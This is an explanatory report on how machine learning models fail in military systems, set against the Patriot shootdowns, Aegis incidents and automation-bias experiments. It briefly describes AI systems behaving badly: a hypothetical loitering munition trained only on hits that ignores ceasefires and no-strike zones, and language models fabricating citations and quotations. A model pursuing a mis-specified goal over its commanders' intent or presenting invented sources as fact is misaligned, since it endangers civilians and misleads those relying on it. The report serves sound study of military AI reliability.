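# How machine learning systems fail in military use, and why militaries have little experience managing the failures

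## How machine learning software fails, and how militaries manage other failures

In machine learning, developers make software by fitting its behaviour to example data instead of writing rules. The result is a machine learning model. Armed forces use these models to recognise vehicles in drone video, steer uncrewed aircraft, rank possible targets, predict which engine will break down next and draft intelligence reports. A language model, the kind used in chatbots, is a machine learning model that produces text.

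Every military has routines for handling equipment failures. Militaries developed most of these routines for parts, which wear out at rates engineers can measure, and for conventional code, which programmers can read when it fails. A trained model does not wear out, and programmers learn almost nothing from reading it. This section examines what happens when militaries with these routines adopt machine learning software.

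A 1991 accident shows the older sort of failure. On 25 February, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the GAO, the audit arm of the US Congress, traced the failure to arithmetic. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its 24-bit registers lost a little precision when it converted the count into a number with a fractional part. The error grew in proportion to running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.34 seconds after a hundred. The battery had been running for over a hundred hours, and at the speed of a Scud, an error of 0.34 seconds put the radar's search area 687 metres off.

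Once investigators knew the cause, they could calculate the shift for any running time, predict when tracking would fail (after about 20 hours) and identify the machine instructions responsible. Restarting the system every few hours would have avoided the problem. The Army had already corrected the software, but the new version did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the failure.

### How a model learns

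The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes readable code from trained models in much the same way. It treats older, rule-based AI as "just software" because people wrote its rules in a programming language, other people can read them, and standard software tests apply. It treats machine learning as new.

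Training goes roughly like this. Developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer: a photograph, stored as a long list of pixel values, and a label, 1 if it contains a tank and 0 if it doesn't. They choose a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. At first the function's answers are useless. A training program runs the examples through it, measures how far each answer falls from the label, and nudges the parameters in whatever direction shrinks the gap. In symbols, it looks for

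$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the function with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the measure of error. When the error is small enough the developers freeze the parameters, and the frozen function is the model. Most models learn nothing further once they are in use.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, compare this to drawing a curve through dots. In their toy example, eleven dots lie close to the parabola $y=x^2$. The fitted curve follows the parabola well where the dots are close together. In a wide gap there are no dots to constrain the curve, so a flexible function can stray far from the parabola. It still returns a value for every point in the gap, with nothing to distinguish that value from an accurate one.

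A programmer inspecting a trained vision model may find hundreds of millions of parameters (billions in a language model). In a traditional statistical model, each parameter usually has a meaning, such as the extra stopping distance per tonne of vehicle weight, but no single parameter in a vision model stands for "has a turret". The code around the parameters mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be correct even when the model's answers are wrong. So developers judge a model by counting its mistakes on examples held back from training, and they assume that future inputs will resemble those examples.

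### Kinds of failure

That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) describe a hypothetical model trained mostly on desert terrain and then used in jungle warfare. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose image classifier for *Beyond Benchmarks*, using 289 pictures of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The same unchanged model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, a difference the researchers attribute to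 video quality. The sample is small and they were not trying to build a good classifier, so the results don't indicate how accurate the best military software is, but they show how much one model's accuracy can vary between videos.

A model can also fail when the images look the same but other conditions change. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) includes changes in the base rate, meaning how common the target is in the population being searched. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary lorries looks tolerable if launchers make up half its test images, but on a road where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, it produces about fifty false alarms for each real one. The meaning of a pattern can also change. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that ranks a site as hostile because it matches sites from earlier conflicts, although the site has since become a civilian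 logistics centre. Other cases never enter the training data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) raises this problem for software that predicts aircraft maintenance. A catastrophic failure often destroys the aircraft's data along with the aircraft, so the model learns mainly from failures that crews survived.

A model can also give right answers for a bad reason. Training favours any feature that correlates with the correct label, relevant or not. If every training photograph of an enemy launcher shows it on a concrete pad, a model that responds to concrete will pass any test made from the same set of photographs, then miss launchers parked in a wood. Language models do something similar with wording. Stadelmann and colleagues report that a model was told outright that a surgeon was a boy's father, yet answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, apparently because the question looks like a well-known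 riddle with that answer. Few people would make that mistake, which is partly why such errors are hard to anticipate.

Opponents will look for these weaknesses. An adversarial input is one designed by an opponent to make a model err, such as a paint scheme that breaks up the pattern a recognition model responds to. Such a scheme need not look like ordinary camouflage, which works on human eyes. Errors caused by bad weather come and go with the weather, but an enemy who finds a pattern that works will use it again and choose when to do so.

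Many models attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how well that confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 900 of every thousand identifications marked 90% will be correct. Suppose a display shows a gunner only identifications marked above 90%, but just 60% of those are right. Four in ten of the labels on the screen are then wrong, and nothing on the display reveals it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that marked all its correct answers 99% and all its wrong ones 95% would discriminate perfectly but still mislead anyone who took the 95% at face value.

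Fabrication occurs only in models that generate content. A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are trained to produce likely text, which is often true, but a false sentence reads the same as a true one. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the Australian government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court. The military equivalent would be an intelligence summary that cites a non-existent radio intercept, with a plausible date and serial number.

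Finally, the developers may have specified the wrong goal. Training adjusts the software to reduce a single number, and the developers' intentions shape the result only through that number and the training examples. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area before diving on a target. If its developers score it on vehicles hit and leave ceasefires and no-strike zones out of the score, training does nothing to make it observe either. Browne and Bailey use such a munition to explain alignment, the match between what a system does and what its commanders intend. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which software looks for anomalies in enemy movements and an anomaly is defined as a sharp departure from normal. The software never flags an enemy who changes habits a little every week.

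### When every copy makes the same mistake

So far these are errors by one model. Militaries buy equipment in quantity, though, and copies of a model are exact.

Suppose ten drones each misidentify a certain object 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten err together is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If they run the same model and see the same scene, they may all err whenever one does, and the chance rises to as much as 10%. Drones at different heights and angles see slightly different scenes, so the true figure lies somewhere in between.

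| For one object and ten drones | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones in error | 1 | 1 |
| At least one drone errs | 65% | 10% |
| Six or more err | about 1 in 6,800 | 10% |
| All ten err | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The average is the same in both columns, but the errors cluster differently. Whether that clustering does harm depends on what the drones are for. If a single wrong attack would be a disaster, shared errors make that disaster less likely. But they also remove most of the protection a commander gets from having the drones check one another. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software agents: correlated errors help when any one failed step ruins the task, and hurt when the system fails only if every part fails.

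The best measurements of how close real copies come to the right-hand column involve language models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment of 18,000 missions in which one software agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. The shared model accounts for at least part of this link, because the link weakened when the experimenters put a different model in the second position. The handoff itself could also link the two agents' failures.

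Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to factual questions. They converted the correlation between the copies' errors, $\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With $N=10$ and $\rho=0.70$, this comes to about 1.4. Forty copies did no better than five. The questions are about popular misconceptions, which may raise the correlation.

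Buying from several suppliers helps less than hoped. Begin and colleagues raised the figure from 1.4 to about 2.2 by using different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because all three companies trained them on much the same internet data. None of these experiments involved drones or cameras, so the figures do not transfer directly to target recognition, but models from different suppliers probably share many errors there too.

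Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, had already warned of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons of one type fail at once and attack their own side. The warning covered all autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), including ones that run on hand-written rules. Copies of ordinary software share errors too. Other Patriots running the same version had the same clock error as the battery at Dhahran. But that error depended on how long each battery had been running, so a battery restarted an hour earlier was nearly unaffected. A machine learning model's errors depend on the scene, and units in the same battle tend to face the same scenes, so their copies of a model are more likely to fail together.

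### What the conventional tools assume

Engineers describe the reliability of equipment with a failure rate, or its inverse, the mean time between failures (MTBF). If twenty radios run for 500 hours each and five fail, the MTBF is 2,000 hours. With the mean time to repair (MTTR), planners can also work out availability, the share of time the equipment is usable. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the usual formula, MTBF/(MTBF + MTTR), to software agents. These calculations assume that an hour of use next month will be like an hour of use last month. But a model's errors depend on the kind of input it receives, and hardly at all on how long it has been running. The TNO classifier's failure rate was 12%, 19% or 55%, depending on the video.

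The unit of counting matters as well. Stadelmann and colleagues take an inspection model that is right on 95% of images and give it items that each need thirty images. The chance of at least one error per item is $1-0.95^{30}$, about 78.5%. (This treats the thirty errors as independent. If they bunch on a few difficult items, fewer items suffer.)

Failure rates can still be estimated for learned software where conditions are fairly steady and someone records how much the software is used. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode, and divided them by miles driven. Two of the four companies showed clear improvement over time. But for two of the four, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as they would if the failures were random and unconnected, which makes any estimated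 rate less certain. This uncertainty arose even though the cars were driving in peacetime traffic in one state and their mileage was recorded.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers fill in a table before a system enters service. For each part, they write down how it can fail, what would follow, how anyone would notice and what would prevent it. The method assumes that people can list the possible failures. Alblas and colleagues point out that it suits rule-based systems, whose behaviour someone has specified, but that nobody can go through every possible image. Pan and colleagues fill in such a table for AI, with rows for failures such as distribution shift and miscalibration. The table is useful, but it lists kinds of failure without the inputs that cause them. The TNO team tried to recover those inputs from test results by having a second model group test images and describe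 in words what each group had in common. This identified artificial disturbances in photographs of dogs, but the descriptions overlapped for military vehicles, and the team does not think the method can yet work without people.

Redundancy means fitting a spare so that one failure does not stop the system. If two independent units each work 90% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one works. Two copies of one model may give little more than 90%, because their errors can coincide. A person is in some ways a better spare, since human and machine errors have different causes and should coincide less often. But the person needs a working radio link and must actually check the machine's output, and people tend to accept it without enough checking (automation bias). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions,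 argues that autonomy is most attractive where communications fail and a human fail-safe is hardest to keep. Civilian engineers can often make the machine stop when conditions leave its tested range, but *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) observes that in war stopping may also be a failure.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions before the military fields it. In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these trials. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set out separate procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A trial is informative if the war resembles it and troops receive the same system that passed. Both conditions are harder to meet with machine learning. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, comprehensive testing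 is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable in practice, small changes in input can alter those outputs, many models are opaque, they have so many parameters, and their behavior depends in complicated ways on the training data. Rare errors may take thousands of simulated sorties to appear, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers did not try. The model may also change after the trial, since updates are one of the main attractions of software. Pan and colleagues treat test evidence as expiring when the model or its data change.

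Accident investigators assume that they can find the cause of a failure and remove it without affecting anything else. Both assumptions held at Dhahran. When a machine learning model fails, investigators can replay the input and reproduce the error, but they will find no faulty instruction. The usual repair is to retrain the model, which adjusts many parameters at once and may change answers that used to be right. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that techniques for making AI more robust tend to reduce performance elsewhere.

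Replaying the input also requires a recording of it. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and their recordings revealed the clock problem two weeks before the attack. This was a near miss, a failure that someone catches or that happens to do no harm, and the Army learned of it early enough to help. But Army officials assumed that nobody else ran a battery for eight hours straight.

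### Model errors, software faults and bad data

A system that contains a machine learning model can also fail for other reasons. Suppose a strike meant for a missile launcher destroys a fire station. The cause was a model error if the camera image was sharp and the code ran as written, but the recognition model labelled a fire engine as a launcher. It was an ordinary software fault, like the Patriot's clock error, if the model correctly found a launcher two streets away but a mistake in the code that turns image positions into map coordinates moved the strike. It was bad data if the model and the code worked correctly, but the coordinates came from a database entry that nobody had updated since the fire brigade took over the site from the army.

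Investigators can distinguish bad data, software faults and model errors by checking the input first. If a correct and current input would have produced the right output, the problem was bad data. If the input was fine but the code did not do what its designers specified, the problem was a software fault. If the input was fine and the code ran as specified but the output was still wrong, the problem was model error.

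Some failures are hard to classify. Wrong labels in the training data cause model errors even when every input in the field is accurate, so "bad data" here means only data that goes into the system in use. The civilian logistics centre that a model ranks as hostile is also a model error, though from outside it looks much like the result of an old database entry. A failure can also have several causes. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, so the repair goes wrong even though no component has failed on its own.

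These failures need different remedies. A programmer can correct a software fault, and the correction will work on every machine that receives it. A model error requires retraining the model or limiting where troops may use it. Retraining does not correct an outdated record, which would lead to the same mistake with a new model or with a human planner using a paper map.

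## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq used no machine learning. Engineers had written the rules the computer used to tell missiles from aircraft, and the Army had decades of testing and one earlier war to learn from. That makes the shootdowns, which an unreadable model did not cause, a baseline for the later cases.

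Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer compares the object's location, speed and electronic emissions with stored criteria. The computer also uses the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a soldier decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a soldier stops it.

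The batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

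### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew saw a missile symbol heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both crew members instantly.

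The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which listed many contributing factors. One was Patriot's very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

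The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder was another contributing factor. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before take-off and found it working, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. They thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation. Some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The RAF board counted the missing code as a contributing factor too, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

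The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the RAF board suspected that this was partly why they lacked the unencrypted codes. The board also thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It called the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters, though soldiers still made the decision to fire.

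If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal described them as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence described them as fully trained, and both may be true. The RAF board criticized their training for covering generic threats and spending too little time on false alarms. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

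Operational testing had apparently already caught this problem. *Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024), a study of military software accidents, cites Paul Scharre's finding that testers had seen that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the problem or added it to the crews' training.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a summary by US Central Command. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. Each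 report made the others more credible, and the operators grew "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The agreement among three stations may have been weak evidence of a missile. Ding describes a theory by Theodore Postol of MIT that when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories resembling those of ballistic missiles. If this happened, a second radar nearby helped create the error it seemed to confirm. Postol called this an informed guess, and the public summary did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

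Human oversight was also weak. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses review, which found that the operator had accepted the computer's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information available. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, unlike the crew that hit the Tornado, but the summary gave no details of the violations.

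There had been warnings. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, saw crews deal with missile tracks where nothing was flying and American aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. There had been similar trouble in 1991. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that signals from radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars confused Patriot before the air war, and that units later switched from automatic to manual firing. Yet Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that by 2002 the Army's written guidance made automatic engagement the default.

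### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft) and gave a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1, though the ratio is closer to 4,600 to 1. It compares friendly flights with enemy missiles and does not include enemy aircraft.

The ratio matters because of base rates. Suppose the computer detects all $M$ enemy missiles, and mistakes a fraction $p$ of $F$ friendly flights for missiles. The share of missile alarms that are really friendly aircraft is then

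$$\frac{pF}{pF+M}$$

If the computer mistook one in every thousand of the 41,000 flights for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms. With only nine real missiles, those would be 82% of all alarms, and trusting the alarm would be disastrous. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made only about 4% of alarms false, and trusting them would have been sensible.

During the war, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate is very low, but there were also few real targets, and two of the eleven objects the batteries engaged were friendly. (Ding gives three out of twelve, apparently by including the F-16 that fired on a battery.) About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could happen.

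The Defense Science Board blamed three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix. Air defence systems also shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's software, displays and operating rules suited heavy missile attacks, in which crews would need to act fast and trust the computer, but conditions in Iraq were very different. A machine learning model can fail for much the same reason when it meets conditions that differ from its training data, but investigators could find Patriot's mismatch by reading its rules.

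### Decisions made years earlier

Ding argues that many such accidents begin in procurement, long before troops receive the software. The study covers three accidents and one success. The accidents are the USS Vincennes crew's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot incidents, and the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The success is planning software that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul.

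Ding used process tracing, which means following the decisions that led to an outcome and checking them against what rival theories predict. The sources were official investigations, declassified documents, an archive of expert discussions about computer mishaps, and interviews with contractors and officials. Ding looks at how organisations bought and built the system, while the usual theories of such accidents, normal accident theory and high reliability theory, concentrate on how organisations run a system already in service.

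Military software usually follows a "waterfall" process. Officials set the requirements, contractors design and build the product, and troops try it near the end, when basic changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays and leave some hazards undiscovered. Other hazards are found too late to redesign the product, so they stay in it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

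The naval accidents also fit the argument. The Navy had introduced the McCain's touch-screen steering without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In Kabul, by contrast, developers had worked with users from early on. When the number of flights overloaded the planning software, the developers used comments from the staff running the airlift to make several repairs within 12 hours.

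This is good evidence that late feedback contributes to accidents, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes. All four cases are American, and Ding acknowledges that several causes overlap in each accident. The one success lasted 17 days and involved scheduling software, whose errors are less likely to kill people than a missile battery's. Earlier feedback might well have narrowed Patriot's criteria and improved its displays, but it would not have delivered the missing communications equipment or repaired the Tornado's transponder. The Defense Science Board also thought the problems of poor identification and information sharing extended well beyond Patriot, so Patriot's development cannot fully explain them.

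### The Navy's approach

The Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them without human input. Its crews can turn on separate automatic functions for sending identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, identifying tracks and removing false ones, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita consider the two systems' capabilities very similar, and think the main difference was how the services used them. Army doctrine favoured automatic operation, and one critic described the Army's training as "rote drills". The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even in automatic modes, and taught them that the equipment could fail.

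The difference is easy to exaggerate. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and told crews to bring in other units to examine a contact that did not answer. But if time was short, it told them to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew following that advice with one minute to decide might have fired on the Tornado too.

Favouring human judgement can also fail, as it did when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian boats when its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. They reported that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing, and the missiles they fired killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as the reverse of automation bias, because the crew failed to accept correct information from a machine.

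Ding puts more of the blame on the display. It showed altitude but not whether the altitude was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had argued for adding an indicator, but granted that managers had some valid objections, including limited screen space. According to one reconstruction, Aegis also gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and reused the old number for a Navy plane landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the Navy plane instead of the airliner.

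In a similar accident on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi cruise missile. Both airmen ejected safely, and a second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. As in the Tornado accident, the crew on duty relied on IFF without knowing that it was broken. The system had failed repeatedly, and the ship's data link was unreliable too. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. Investigators held the commanding officer responsible, but the Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and it spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

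### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents are a poor guide to how often people accept bad advice from a computer, because investigators rarely study the times when someone rejected it. Researchers can control the advice in a survey experiment, as Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

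Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten scored ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

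People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. Most participants knew little about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

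| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed answer when adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second row includes rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, which the public largely ignored.

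Military education may explain some of this, but the comparison cannot establish it. The public group did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public group also took the test in several countries and in 2022, before AI chatbots became common.

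The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Many of these "rejections" may therefore be people keeping an answer that was already right. The researchers also caution that their measure does not separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

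Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested cadets rather than serving officers, and their online quiz did not reproduce the pressure of a missile that may be a minute away. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko within the US military, but it was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare hypothetical options, so it measured stated trust rather than what officers do when a computer gives them wrong advice. The groups they want to test next include experienced officers and sergeants.

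### What the Army changed

In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed several changes: satellite radio links to higher headquarters, revised procedures, and software to identify objects better and match tracks from different sensors. The RAF's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

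The Army also limited automatic firing. According to an Army manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They can still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. Because this restriction relies on the computer's classification of the target, it would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, which the computer had classified as missiles.

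The Defense Science Board had recommended giving operators more control. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, grew less optimistic about this approach. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the think tank CNAS, he argued that people are very bad at watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs. A manual mode helps only if operators have the time, information and training to disagree with the computer.

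Several of these lessons apply directly to learned software, where base rates and shared errors matter just as much. Early feedback from troops should help too, since they can notice a confusing display without understanding the model behind it. But if militaries update machine learning systems frequently, as Ding proposes, they have to test each retrained model again.

Tightening the criteria is harder with a machine learning system. Engineers could read Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile, see that it covered far more than Iraq's weapons, and narrow it. A learned classifier has no such definition to edit, and retraining it on more descending jets could make it worse at recognising missiles. The Defense Science Board's proposal for safe return corridors avoids this problem. If a battery may not fire into a corridor, an aircraft there is safe from it even when the software mistakes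 the aircraft for a missile.

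## Target recognition software that failed outside its tests

A recognition model trained on labelled pictures of missile launchers may fail on a launcher that looks different from the pictures.

To train a detector, people draw a labeled rectangle around every vehicle in thousands of images. The model learns to output its own rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training reduces a combined measure of misplaced rectangles, wrong labels, missed vehicles and false alarms. Early stages of the trained model usually respond to small patterns such as edges, and later stages to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels.

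A truck carrying a missile looks like a long shape above a row of wheels from the side, but from straight above it looks like a rectangle with no visible wheels. People who know trucks easily connect the two views, but a model may not unless its training images included both under the same label. Snow changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. In a thermal image, a truck with a warm engine stands out, but one that has been parked overnight may nearly match the road. With radar, even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). An enemy can also change a vehicle's appearance on purpose with paint, netting or branches.

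### The Air Force test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well with images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given images from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was still about 90%.

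Simpson's 90% figure referred to the model's own confidence, not to an earlier test result as the headline suggests, so the model was poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate. If it gave 100 detections a score of 90% each, a user who trusted the scores would expect 10 errors, but at the accuracy Simpson gave there would be about 75.

Engineers often measure calibration by sorting detections into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with the share that turned out right:

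$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert a_k-c_k\rvert$$

$n$ is the total number of detections, $n_k$ is the number in band $k$, $a_k$ is the share of those that were right, and $c_k$ is their average score. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. If the average score is 0.90 and the accuracy is 0.25, the error is at least 0.65, regardless of how the scores were spread.

The same wrong detections would do less harm if the software gave them low confidence scores. Suppose a headquarters passes every detection scored above 80% to its strike planners and sends the rest to an analyst. If the software scores all 100 detections at 90%, the planners receive every one, including the 75 false ones. At 25%, they would all go to the analyst instead, who would spend an afternoon checking them.

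A bad score also distorts any evidence that people combine with it. Say there is a radio intercept that is three times as likely if a missile is really there. Multiplying the odds by three gives

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times 3=27 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.25}{0.75}\times 3=1$$

An officer who starts from the model's score ends up 96% sure, but starting from the model's real accuracy would leave the officer only 50% sure, which is hardly enough to justify a strike.

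Developers can correct badly calibrated confidence scores with a formula fitted to test results. But this requires labelled images from the new sensor, and testing the model on those images would already show that it is failing.

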